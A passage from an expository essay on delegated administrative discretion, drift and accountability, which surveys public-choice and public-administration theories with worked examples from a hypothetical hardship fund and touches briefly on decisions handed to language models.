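# Delegated Discretion in Automated Administrative Decisions: Criteria, Drift and Accountability

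## What discretion is, and how it passes to a machine

Administrative discretion is a public authority's freedom to choose among outcomes that the governing rules permit. A housing officer uses it to decide which family gets a vacant flat, and an inspectorate uses it to decide which kitchens to visit. Legislatures grant it because they cannot foresee every case, and they usually attach criteria, which are the rules, factors or goals by which the official is supposed to decide. Some criteria determine nearly the whole decision, but others, such as "need", "merit" or "waste", leave most of it to the official. Agencies have for some time handed parts of these decisions to software, including programs that apply written rules, statistical scores and, more recently, language models, which take their instructions in ordinary prose.

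The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis gave the best-known definition in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). An officer has discretion wherever the "effective limits" of the office still allow a choice "among possible courses of action or inaction". Inaction includes the choices of the inspector who never visits and the prosecutor who never charges, which are seldom recorded. Because the limits must be effective in practice, an officer whom nobody can check has discretion in Davis's sense even over choices that the law forbids. A narrower definition, choice among permitted outcomes, separates the problem of detecting officials who break a clear rule from the problem of officials who use a loose rule and may have committed no violation to detect. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite Davis's as the early,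 broad definition and remark that it does not sort discretion by task or context.

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished two weak senses of "discretion" from a strong one. In one weak sense, an official has discretion when applying a standard takes judgement. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to work out who they are, but the order has an answer and he can get it wrong. In the other weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody has the authority to reverse him. An official has discretion in the strong sense when the standards don't settle the decision, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. Critics may still think the sergeant's choice stupid or spiteful, but they cannot accuse him of disobeying. A good deal of the argument over loose criteria is about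 which of the two orders a phrase like "greatest need" resembles. The official has discretion only in the first weak sense if there is a fact about who is neediest, but in the strong sense if the phrase leaves him to decide what need consists of.

### From rule to goal

Criteria lie on a scale from rules, such as "income below a set line", to bare goals, such as "relieve hardship". Between them are standards, such as "insufficient means", followed by lists of factors to weigh (income, dependants, health, debt). In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it. A posted speed limit is a rule in this sense, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow treats this distinction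 as separate from how complex a law is, which is useful for software because a benefits program can have thousands of branches and still leave nothing to choose at the moment of decision. A list of factors looks more exact than a single vague word, but it may bind the official no more tightly if nobody has fixed the weights.

Lawyers do not agree on where the boundaries fall. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) argues that they do not even agree on what the scale measures, so the labels work best as an image. It suggests asking whether the lawgiver was trying to be precise and so leave less room for discretion. Both ends of the scale have drawn objections. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* opens with two cases. In one, a state judge barred a liquor board from refusing future licence applications until it wrote rules to flesh out a vague "public interest" standard. In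 the other, a federal court ordered the Federal Communications Commission to hear requests for waivers from its radio-channel rules, because inflexible rules without waivers also raised legal difficulties.

For example, a city might run a hardship fund with 100 applicants and money for 20 grants. If the criterion is "income below a set line" and exactly 20 applicants fall below it, a reviewer with the payslips can accept only one list of winners. If 30 applicants fall below the line, the rule determines only who is eligible, and there are 30,045,015 ways to choose the 20 winners. A tie-break such as "earliest application first" reduces the possible lists to one again.

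Now the city changes the criterion to "greatest need" without defining it. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people from 100, but a sensible reviewer would not accept all of them. Suppose everyone agrees that 5 applicants are desperate and must win, and that 55 are so comfortable that a grant to any of them would be absurd. The other 15 grants then go to people among the 40 in the middle, which allows 40,225,345,056 different lists that the reviewer cannot fault.

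The discretion left by a list of factors can fall anywhere between these figures. Suppose the city scores each applicant on income and on number of dependants, adds the two scores, and lets the caseworker decide only their relative weight. As the weight moves from all on income to all on dependants, any two applicants change places at most once. A hundred applicants make 4,950 pairs, so there are at most 4,951 possible lists, ties aside. Adding "and any other relevant circumstances" brings the count back into the billions.

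Criteria are weak when many incompatible decisions satisfy them, so a reviewer cannot call most choices wrong. The lists are incompatible because the city can pay only one of them. Criteria can be more or less weak, and the figure of 40 billion is based on generous assumptions about how much everyone agrees on.

### Two kinds of authority

The hardship fund is a case of allocative authority, the power to decide who receives something scarce, such as housing, grants, or an inspectorate's limited hours. Judgement-based authority is the power to decide whether a case meets a standard that needs interpretation, such as whether an asylum seeker has a "credible fear" or a claimant had "good cause" to miss an appointment. An asylum officer can find that every applicant on a given day has a credible fear, so a reviewer can check each file separately. In the hardship fund, granting money to one person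 means refusing another. A file read alone shows only that its applicant was a reasonable choice, so a reviewer has to compare it with the others.

Administrative lawyers draw a related distinction between judging whether a legal condition is met and choosing what follows. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a local health authority that must act when it finds a vendor selling rotten fruit, by closing the shop, imposing a fine or publishing the matter in the local newspaper. The official judges whether the fruit is rotten, a word the law leaves undefined, and then picks the consequence. The consequence need not involve scarcity, since a fine for one vendor takes nothing from the next. On Covilla's account, German law readily accepts the choice of consequence but confines judgement about the condition to specific cases. Spanish lawyers still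 dispute whether such a judgement has one right answer or several, which is close to Dworkin's question. Both kinds of judgement already limit automation in Germany, where the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a statute authorises it and the case involves neither discretion nor any margin of assessment.

### Drift

Drift is a systematic departure of decisions from the purpose for which the power to make them was delegated. It differs from error, such as misreading a payslip, which can affect any applicant and can be found by checking the decision against the criterion. It also differs from inconsistency, where two caseworkers rank the same file differently, or one caseworker ranks it differently at different times. Random inconsistency is unfair to the people it affects, but unlike drift, it does not systematically change who gets the money over many cases.

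"Drift" also suggests movement over time, and engineers use it that way for a model whose inputs have changed since its training. Here it means a departure from the purpose, which a decision-maker can make from the first day. A change over the years can also be proper. If fuel prices double, for example, a hardship fund should probably pay more heating bills.

When criteria are weak, drift can be seen only across many decisions. Suppose that 20 of the 40 middling applicants live in the caseworker's own district, and that all 15 open grants go to people in that group. Each grant passes review, and the complete list is one of the 40 billion acceptable ones. But a lottery among the 40 would give every grant to that district only about once in 2.6 million draws. The pattern justifies asking questions but doesn't prove drift, because the district may simply be poorer. To show drift, a critic needs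 some account of what the fund was for, and the weaker the criteria, the easier that account is to contest.

Drift can favour a private preference or a presumed public interest. A private preference is what the decision-maker wants for itself, such as money, an easier day, a better career, or favour to friends and causes. A caseworker who sends grants to her neighbours to please them is acting on one. A presumed public interest is what the decision-maker believes to be good for the public, though the law has not said so. A caseworker acts on this if she always puts families with children ahead of single pensioners because she is sure that children are the better use of public money. The two caseworkers' lists of recipients may look identical. Whether a language model wants anything is disputed, so it is safer to speak of its leaning, meaning a consistent tendency to favour some outcomes where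 the instructions leave the matter open.

### Accountability

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, separates two uses of the word. It can mean a virtue, which is a quality that makes an official praiseworthy, or a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which others can hold the official to account. Only the mechanism can be present or absent as a matter of fact. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines the mechanism as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the body that delegated the power, and courts usually are not that body.

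The relation runs through three stages. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, with explanations and justifications where something has gone wrong. The forum can then question the actor, about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens breaks this down into seven conditions:

1. there is a relationship between an actor and a forum;
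2. the actor has an obligation to come forward;
3. the actor must explain and justify;
4. what the actor explains is its own conduct;
5. the forum can pose questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the last of these is necessary, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a penalty, even if nobody imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress, sometimes by getting parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency.

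On this definition, accountability requires transparency but also more. If the city publishes its 20 winners on a website, no particular body has to read the list and nobody has to defend it. If a refused applicant can bring the caseworker before a tribunal that may quash the decision, all seven conditions hold. Weak criteria make the sixth condition harder to meet, because the tribunal can ask why one applicant beat another but has little to measure the answer against. Goldsmith and Yang describe a similar trade-off, in which decisions become less standard as discretion grows, and audits and performance reviews that rely on standard processes become harder to apply. They add that discretion and accountability are compatible in principle, since officials with wide discretion mostly still have to justify what they do.

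### Three kinds of system

Coded rules are the oldest kind. Programmers write out conditions and results, and the computer applies them to every file in the same way. Turning the legal text into code involves choices. Even for a rule as precise as "income below a set line", a programmer has to decide whether income means last month's or last year's, whether child support counts, and what happens when a field is blank. For "greatest need", the programmer must invent a formula, and the program can then produce only one list out of billions. Estonia considered a draft law that would have let such programs, known as expert systems, make discretionary decisions, with internal guidelines setting out the alternatives open to the algorithm. According to Covilla, critics said the draft was too cautious about newer technology and overlooked cases where human judgement is essential.

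To produce a trained score, software finds the features that went with some outcome in old files and uses them to give each new applicant a number. The agency then pays the 20 applicants with the highest numbers. Someone has to choose the outcome. A score trained to predict whom earlier caseworkers paid will reproduce their habits, good and bad, while one trained to predict who later lost their home measures need by the risk of eviction. People also choose which files to learn from, which features to use and where to put the cut-off. Covilla thinks the case for machine learning is strongest for discretionary decisions that already depend on correlations and predictions, such as where to send the fruit inspectors.

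Language models learn from large bodies of text to produce text, and an agency directs them in prose. It can paste in 100 applications, ask for the twenty in greatest need, and get back a list with reasons, without first turning the goal into a formula. Choice enters through the wording of the instruction and the selection of a model and version. The model fills in what the instruction leaves open according to tendencies produced by its developer's training, perhaps with some chance variation between runs. Covilla would use these models to complement human decision-makers by doing routine work such as first drafts. Goldsmith and Yang expect more from having an official question and refine the output, which may lead to a better-informed decision that is easier to trace.

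### What is in dispute

The oldest disagreement is about how officials behave when their criteria are weak. Some writers expect them to serve themselves. Others expect them to serve the public as they understand it, especially the street-level officials who meet the public or handle its files one by one. Writers also disagree about whether software changes this. Goldsmith and Yang trace that disagreement to a debate over earlier office computing, between scholars who thought that automation curtails discretion and scholars who thought that better information enables officials to use it well. They report evidence for both views and a consensus that much depends on the task. Goldsmith and Yang think AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution. A related view is that discretion lies with the people who design, configure or buy the system, whose choices then bind every case.

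A language model, unlike a table of rules, may have leanings of its own, and these may resemble self-interest, a view of the public good, or neither. It is also unclear how much of an official's restraint comes from things a model may lack, such as a career to lose. If a model produced the hardship fund's list, someone must still be the actor in Bovens's sense, and the candidates include the caseworker who accepted the list, the manager who wrote the instruction and the company that trained the model.

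## The view that officials with loose criteria serve themselves

On this view, officials who may choose among many permitted outcomes will tend to choose the ones that suit them. Most people who hold it are economists, or political scientists who borrow from economics, and they assume that officials act from the same self-interest as buyers and sellers. The argument applies even to officials who are not corrupt, as long as they want something the legislature does not want, and catching and correcting them would take more resources than the legislature is willing to spend.

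The American scholars McCubbins, Noll and Weingast began a 1987 article from the premise that political control of agencies is a principal-agent problem. A principal asks an agent to do something that benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and cannot perfectly or cheaply enforce the agent's promise to do it. In government, the principal is the coalition that passed a law, and the agent is the bureau that carries it out. The standard remedy is to reward the agent by results and to pay for monitoring. Both require someone who can tell good results from bad, which is hard when the criteria are weak.

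### The bureau that wants a larger budget

The economist William Niskanen gave the view its first formal theory in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He listed what the head of a bureau might want: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and ease in managing the bureau and making changes. He argued that all of these grow with the bureau's total budget, so its head will try to make the budget as large as possible. He developed the argument at book length in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

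A bureau offers the legislature a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, rather than selling by the unit as a shop does. The legislature knows what the service is worth to it but not what it costs to provide, so the bureau can make an all-or-nothing offer and expand until the total value of its work barely exceeds the total cost. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, describes how the bureau deceives the legislature by exaggerating the cost of any smaller output, so that a more modest programme looks like a bad bargain.

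In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of a service is worth about 200, and each further unit is worth 1 less. The average cost starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with each unit. A competitive industry would stop at 100 units, where the last unit is worth what it costs, and consumers would have a surplus of 5,000. The bureau produces about 167 units, the last of which is worth 33 and costs 158, and the consumers' surplus falls to zero. The bureau produces this excessive output as cheaply as anyone could, so an auditor looking for waste would find none. The bureau carries what Niskanen calls "fat" only where demand is high enough for the budget to exceed the cost.

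Niskanen thought the budget was an adequate proxy for officials' aims, even when they care little about money and a lot about making changes in the public interest. He added that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets. So his theory doesn't distinguish a private preference from a presumed public interest, and a growing budget isn't evidence for one over the other.

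His bureaucrats also exploit ignorance about costs more than loose criteria. Weak criteria are a problem for his remedies, though. He suggested paying a bureau's top staff more when they produce a given output on a smaller budget, or contracting the work out to private firms, and he conceded that both would need better measures of output. A highways department can count the miles it has repaired, but neither remedy can begin at a fund told to relieve hardship until someone decides what counts as relief.

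Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen had left the legislature out. In his model, the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the bureau choose the level, which no sensible buyer would do. Niskanen had already answered this in his book, arguing that the committees that oversee bureaus attract legislators who want more of the service than their colleagues do, and that these committees present the full legislature with a single budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe replied that most of the blame could then belong to the legislature for how it organises budget decisions, and that research on budgeting had found appropriations committees to be frugal. When they kept Niskanen's budget-maximising official but gave the legislature an active part, they found that output was no longer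 necessarily too large.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set out to refute this kind of argument and ended up with his own version of it. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he still assumed that officials are self-interested, but he rejected the idea that they seek larger budgets. He argued that a larger budget benefits everyone in the bureau, while the official who fights for it does the work and gets a small share of the gain. Senior officials, who have the most influence, gain least from money that passes straight through to claimants. Dunleavy expected them to want interesting policy work in a small, elite unit close to ministers, and to push routine work out to separate agencies and contractors, which he called bureau-shaping. Applied to a hardship fund, Niskanen's theory predicts that the fund will grow, while Dunleavy's predicts that its senior staff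 will get someone else to process the claims. Self-interest can explain either result afterwards, so the assumption predicts little until someone specifies in advance what officials want.

The evidence that officials maximise their budgets is weak. Niskanen admitted in 1968 that critical tests would be difficult to devise, and proposed comparing bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies. Miller and Moe cite several later studies that found public suppliers less efficient. High costs support only part of the theory, which also predicts that a bureau at the limit of its budget will run efficiently. By 1975 Niskanen had adopted a more complex account of officials' motives. In a later reflection on the book, he acknowledged that he had not derived budget maximisation from any theory of what officials value. He discussed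 an alternative in which they maximise the "discretionary budget", the gap between what the bureau receives and the least it could spend. This alternative is closer to a theory of discretion than the original, because an official who wants that gap wants room to choose.

### When it pays to delegate

Political scientists use a simple model to calculate how much a legislature loses from drift, whatever the official's motive. Outcomes are points on a line. The principal (the legislature) wants outcome 0, and its loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so an outcome of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and an outcome of 1 gives a loss of 1. The outcome is the sum of a policy, which someone chooses, and a condition that nobody controls, such as the severity of the winter. The condition is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and only the agent (the official) sees it before choosing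 the policy.

If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is to set the policy at 0 permanently. The outcome then equals the condition, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average loss is the average square of the condition, or 1/3. If the legislature instead delegates to an agent whose preferred outcome is *b*, the agent sees the condition and adjusts the policy so that the outcome is always *b*, at a loss of *b*². Delegation is therefore better than the rule when *b*² is less than 1/3, or when *b* is below about 0.58.

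On these terms, a legislature should tolerate a fair amount of drift. An official with a *b* of 0.3 gives it a loss of 0.09, roughly a quarter of the loss under the rule, because he responds to conditions that the rule ignores. With a *b* of 0.7 the loss is 0.49, and the rule would be better. The threshold depends on how much conditions vary. If they ranged from −2 to 2, the loss under the rule would be 4/3, and even an official with a *b* of 1.1 would be better than the rule.

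In the model, criteria are a limit on outcomes. A reviewer punishes any outcome further than *w* from 0 severely enough that the agent never risks it. An agent who would like to go beyond *w* therefore goes only as far as *w*.

| Arrangement | Loss if *b* = 0.3 | Loss if *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no discretion | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Discretion, tight criterion (*w* = 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
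| Discretion, moderate criterion (*w* = 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Discretion, loose criterion (*w* = 0.7 or more) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Under the tight criterion, the official with a *b* of 0.7 causes about an eighth of the loss that the rule does, though his wishes have not changed. Delegating to him is worthwhile under any limit below 0.58. Under the loose criterion, he does as he likes. The official with a *b* of 0.3 never wanted to go beyond 0.3, so loosening the criterion past that point doesn't change what he does. A legislature that doesn't know which of the two it has hired therefore takes a much larger risk when its criteria are loose.

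These results depend on a reviewer who observes the outcome and knows where 0 is. The reviewer of a hardship fund with the criterion "greatest need" has no agreed zero point to measure from, so billions of different lists can all pass. The reviewer must also make compliance worthwhile. If the official counts his own losses in the same way, he loses 0.25 by stopping at 0.2 instead of going on to 0.7, so the penalty he expects for going on must exceed that. If the reviewer checks one decision in ten, the penalty itself must exceed 2.5.

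The model also assumes that the agent learns about conditions without effort. A real official may avoid that work. If he never looks into conditions and sets the policy at 0.7, the legislature bears both his bias and the variation that a fixed rule would have left, an average loss of about 0.82. Even an official who shared the legislature's aims would do no better than the fixed rule if he never looked into conditions.

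The model does not explain why an official has a particular *b*. A private preference and a belief about the public interest are equally bad for the legislature if they lie equally far from 0. The model therefore supports the claim that weak criteria permit drift. The claim that the drift will be selfish also requires a theory of motives, such as Niskanen's or Dunleavy's. In rival theories, officials are motivated by a sense of mission instead.

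### Why overseers find drift hard to reverse

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal is a single body with a dependable reviewer. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that American politicians often can't restore their original policy after an agency has departed from it, even if they see everything the agency does.

Passing a law takes the House, the Senate and the President, and the paper assumes for simplicity that each of them can block any change. Suppose the three want different policies and settle on a compromise, but the agency carries out a different policy that still lies within the area bounded by their three preferred policies. At least one of the three must prefer the agency's policy to the compromise and will block a return to it. If the agency's policy falls outside the area, all three can agree that it needs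 correcting. But they now bargain from the agency's policy instead of the old status quo, so they will probably reach a different compromise.

The same can happen on the line used above. Suppose three overseers, each with a veto, prefer outcomes of −0.3, 0 and 0.6, and have agreed on 0. An official with a *b* of 0.7 can safely go to 0.6, because the overseer who prefers 0.6 will veto any move back. The loss, measured from the agreed outcome, is 0.36, slightly more than under the fixed rule. The overseers' disagreement gives the official as much room as a criterion with a *w* of 0.6.

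Drift is also harder to define when an agency has several principals. Each would measure the agency's departure from a different point, and the bargain is the only point they share. McCubbins and colleagues accept that bargain as the standard. They write that drift is a problem for politicians only when it harms the constituents of someone in the coalition that passed the law. An agency could therefore comply perfectly and still serve a few well-connected industries, if that was the bargain. People who complain that officials have abandoned "the public interest" are usually applying a different standard.

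The paper acknowledges limits to this argument. The model assumes that the agency and politicians interact only once, and repeated dealings can produce more complicated results. The President can also fire the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without asking Congress, so he has more power over agencies than the model suggests.

Politicians avoid constant monitoring by relying on "fire alarms", complaints from the groups that a law is supposed to benefit. This works only if those groups can recognise a breach. An applicant refused by the hardship fund can complain, but under a weak criterion he cannot show that he should have received the grant.

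Because punishment after the event is unreliable, McCubbins and colleagues expect politicians to constrain agencies beforehand. They think a coalition that can state the outcome it wants does best to pass a law specifying what the agency must achieve and how. Where the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing, the coalition can use procedure instead. It can assign the burden of proof. A drug company, for example, must show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas a regulator had to show that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. The coalition can also require the agency to give notice, hear objections and publish reasons. The delay gives politicians time to intervene before a new policy has acquired its own supporters. McCubbins and colleagues call the wider strategy "stacking the deck" because the procedures favour the groups the coalition wanted to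 help.

Their main example is American air pollution law. In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency wide flexibility in making rules. The courts then read the law as requiring the agency to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the 1970 coalition had not anticipated this and could not afterwards restore its original policy. In 1977 Congress rewrote the agency's procedures to require a fuller written record and clearer reasons. The case is decent evidence that policy is hard to move back once it has moved, but poor evidence about self-serving officials, since the courts started the change. McCubbins and colleagues say that vague mandates give judges the same opportunity to shape policy as they give agencies.

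Designing procedures to favor particular groups does not always work either. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Steven Balla found that the agency reforming Medicare's payments to doctors responded more to the doctors who expected to lose from the reform than to its intended beneficiaries.

### Many ends and no standard

The economist Michael Jensen made a related argument about company managers in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He opposed asking managers to serve shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers and the community all together. Nobody can maximise several things at once unless they always rise and fall together, so a manager with this instruction must decide for himself how much of one to give up for another. He can justify closing a factory as good for shareholders or keeping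 it open as good for workers. Jensen thought that because no one can show that such a manager has failed, he answers to no one and is free to pursue his own interests even when this harms the company.

Public officials with a list of factors are in much the same position. If a city tells its caseworkers to consider both income and number of dependants but leaves the weights open, a caseworker who wants a particular applicant to win can look for weights that favour him and still follow the city's instructions. She can't do this once the city fixes the weights.

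Jensen's solution was a single objective, the long-run market value of the firm. A hardship fund has no market value, so his account of the problem applies to government better than his solution does. The nearest equivalent is for the city council to publish the trade-off it wants, but that is a political decision, and the council may have written "need" into the scheme precisely to avoid making it. A single score can also distort the work, because officials whom a council judges by the number of grants paid have a reason to start with the easy applications.

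In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi blamed Congress for avoiding decisions by habitually giving agencies broad powers without standards for using them. He argued that officials with no standard to apply end up bargaining with the organised groups closest to the agency, and everyone else bears the consequences. In this account, support from those groups and freedom from trouble are enough to reward officials, even if they take no bribes and don't want a larger budget. Lowi wanted the courts to revive the doctrine of the 1935 *Schechter* case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a statute that gave away legislative power without adequate standards. He also wanted agencies to write formal rules early, so that they would decide fewer cases by negotiation.

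Niskanen and Lowi, often quoted together as critics of bureaucracy, worried about different things. In his essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguishes an administration too large for popular control, a bureaucracy whose power has passed into private hands, and discretionary authority that has stopped responding to the public good. Niskanen's complaint is about size. Lowi thought that private groups gain power over agencies because officials' discretion has no standards, and his argument would apply just as well to a small agency with a shrinking budget.

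Lowi also disagrees with McCubbins and colleagues about vague statutes. He considers a law without standards an abdication, while they argue that a coalition can leave the wording loose and still steer the results by deciding whom the agency must hear and what it must prove. If they are right, the words of a statute are only part of what holds an official to its purpose. Someone who copied "greatest need" from the statute and gave it to a contractor or a computer program, without the hearings and the burden of proof, would then hand over more discretion than the official had.

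## The view that officials with loose criteria serve the public as they see it

Niskanen's theory did not distinguish officials who want money from officials who want to do good, but other writers think the difference matters a lot. In their account, people who choose public work bring their own purposes to it, and loose criteria give them room to act on those purposes. A caseworker who may choose among billions of acceptable lists will look for the people she thinks the hardship fund should help.

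### Why officials work at all

The American public administration scholars James Perry and Lois Wise gave this idea its usual name, public service motivation, in *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990). They defined it as a predisposition to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions. Some of these motives are rational, such as the excitement of making policy or the wish to advance a cause. Others come from norms, such as duty and a belief in social equity, or from emotion, such as compassion for the people a programme serves. They predicted that people with more of this motivation would be more likely to seek public jobs, would do them better, and would need fewer material rewards.

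The definition is broad enough to include an official who took the job to help one group at the expense of others. It also explains officials' effort better than their choices. It can explain why a caseworker stays late, but not which applicant she prefers.

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, the political scientists Brehm and Gates (1997) asked why American officials work when they could withhold effort or work against the policy. They used computer simulations, surveys, observational studies and administrative records from federal, state and local government. They concluded that supervisors' power to coerce explains little of how hard officials work, and that the nature of the job, fellow employees and clients explain more. They also treated officials' own preferences as a limit on what any supervisor can achieve.

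In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996), James Heckman and colleagues reported a similar finding from an American job-training programme. The programme rewarded training centres for their graduates' employment and wages, so a self-interested centre would have admitted the applicants who were easiest to place. Staff instead tended to accept people with lower expected earnings.

Supervision still matters in some settings. In 2013 the New York Police Department began requiring officers to write their superiors a narrative justifying each street stop. Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) describes a study of millions of police records, which found that officers responded strongly to the scrutiny. A stop is easier to supervise than a judgement of need, though, because the officer has to justify a single act to a superior who can assess it.

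### Too many clients, and the wrong kind

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how heavy caseloads affect officials' good intentions. Lipsky, a political scientist, thought that teachers, police officers and welfare workers enter public work partly in the hope of finding meaning in helping people. They then face conflicting goals and more demand than they can meet. A caseworker with 35 hours to assess 100 applications has 21 minutes for each. If a proper assessment takes two hours, she can complete only 17.

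So she rations, perhaps by making people wait, explaining the scheme only to those who ask, or concentrating on applicants whose cases look likely to end well. She also builds routines, such as reading the rent arrears first and skimming the rest. Lipsky argued that such routines together become the policy that the public actually experiences. They are hard to classify as selfish or public-spirited, since skimming makes her day bearable but also frees two hours for a family that needs them.

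Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors for *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003). The workers described first deciding what sort of person they were dealing with, then using, stretching or ignoring the rules to suit. They seldom described themselves as agents of the state applying its rules. Someone they judged honest and hard-working might get help far beyond what the job required, while someone they judged undeserving got the strict procedure. Because the workers chose which stories to tell, the stories are better evidence of how officials understand their work than of how often they decide this way. They do show why written rules may not predict an official's decision well, even when the official isn't seeking money or less work.

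### Discretion as payment

If officials care about policy, a legislature can use discretion to reward them. Gailmard and Patty (2007) model this idea in *Slackers and Zealots*. As in the delegation model described earlier, the outcome is the sum of a policy and a condition no one controls, and the legislature wants the outcome to be 0. But here officials have to study before they can see the condition. Studying takes effort, and the legislature can't pay them for it.

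"Slackers" care only about pay, while "zealots" also care about the outcome. The legislature cannot tell which type it has hired. It decides how far an official may move the policy from 0. The official decides whether to study, sets the policy, and then either stays for a second period or leaves for a better-paid job. An official who wants to stay may still lose the post. In the second period, the legislature can let an official who has become an expert move the policy further.

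A slacker, an official with no policy views, never studies to gain expertise and always leaves. This is unfortunate for the legislature, because a slacker with expertise would carry out its wishes faithfully. A zealot, who does have policy views, may study, because expertise is useful to her if she is free to act on it.

To illustrate the bargain, suppose the condition is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all recruits are zealots who want an outcome of 0.3, and losses are measured by distance from the preferred outcome.

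- With no discretion, the legislature misses its target by 0.5 on average. It does best to let officials move the policy by up to 0.7 in either direction, after which an expert zealot misses the legislature's target by about 0.26 and her own by only 0.09.
- An official who hasn't studied leaves the zealot 0.5 from her target. Studying therefore gains her 0.41 in the first period. If it costs 0.55, one period in office is not worth the trouble.
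- Staying for a second period keeps out a newcomer who has an even chance of being ignorant, which is worth another 0.205 to her. If the lower pay costs her 0.02, the net gain is 0.185. She will study only if her chance of keeping the job is above about 76%.

Gailmard and Patty use this logic to defend secure tenure, which critics often blame for laziness in government. Their model also implies, less obviously, that if nine recruits in ten were zealots, the official in the example would not study even with a guaranteed job, because her replacement would probably do the studying for her.

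The legislature gets expertise, but policy drifts toward what the officials want. In the example, the outcome is exactly what the zealot wanted in seven cases out of ten. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have "politicized competence" or no competence at all, and that neutral experts are not available. The legislature knowingly creates its own problem of control because it would otherwise have to make policy without expertise.

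That conclusion depends on its assumptions. If the official and the legislature want the same outcome, the theory again allows for neutral competence. Officials already have a reason to acquire skills that other employers value, so the argument applies only to expertise that is worth most inside the agency. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) add wages and promotion standards to a related model and find that these can partly solve the problem if they separate slackers from zealots. The theory also fits a specialist drafting pollution standards better than a caseworker with 21 minutes per file.

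### Hiring for bias

The economist Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, goes further and argues that officials should be biased. Sometimes an agency does best with people who favour their clients more than it does, and sometimes with people who are hostile to them. An earlier draft (2004) explains this through effort. An official who investigates carefully makes fewer mistakes, but the agency cannot see how careful she is. If she cares about her clients, she will work harder only when accuracy benefits them.

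Heart patients want surgery only if they need it, so a sympathetic doctor has good reason to get the diagnosis right. But tax cheats want to avoid an audit even more than honest taxpayers do. An inspector who sympathised with taxpayers would have a reason not to investigate thoroughly, so the agency should hire one who is suspicious of them.

A hardship fund falls between these cases. Suppose a grant is worth 10 to an applicant in need and 6 to one who is comfortable, and both kinds are equally common. Careful checking prevents wrongful refusals, which deprive needy applicants of 10, and wrongful payments, which give comfortable applicants 6. Applicants as a group gain from accuracy, so a caseworker who sympathizes with them checks carefully.

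Now suppose that half of the wrongly refused applicants win on appeal, while nobody complains about a grant they should not have received. Needy applicants then gain only 5 from checking, while comfortable ones still lose 6. Applicants as a group are therefore better off if the caseworker does not check, so a hostile caseworker has more reason to check than a sympathetic one. This is true whenever appeals correct more than 40% of wrongful refusals. Improving the appeals system can therefore make it better to hire a less sympathetic official.

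In this model, the official always reports what she finds, so her bias affects only how hard she looks. A real caseworker can also slant what she reports, especially when the criterion is "greatest need". The bias that makes her diligent can then determine who gets the money.

Agencies may not attract officials with the bias they want. The draft argues that when an agency cannot see job applicants' beliefs, it may attract the people it most wants and the people it least wants, while those in the middle stay away. A benefits office might attract both people eager to help claimants and people eager to refuse them. This is most likely where officials have real discretion over something they care about. Raising pay can make matters worse by attracting people who care about neither helping claimants nor refusing them.

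Favouring clients is also different from serving the public, because when money is limited, clients compete for it with people the caseworker never meets. The draft cites a 1964 survey by Peabody in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients important, while only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or help for the public in general.

### Three departures made in good faith

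Public-minded officials can do at least three different things with a loose criterion, and only some of them are drift.

The council deliberately wrote "greatest need" without ranking families against pensioners because its members could not agree. A caseworker who puts families first is using the power the council gave her to fill that gap. Her choice may be unfair if another caseworker puts pensioners first, but the council can end the inconsistency by adding a sentence to the scheme.

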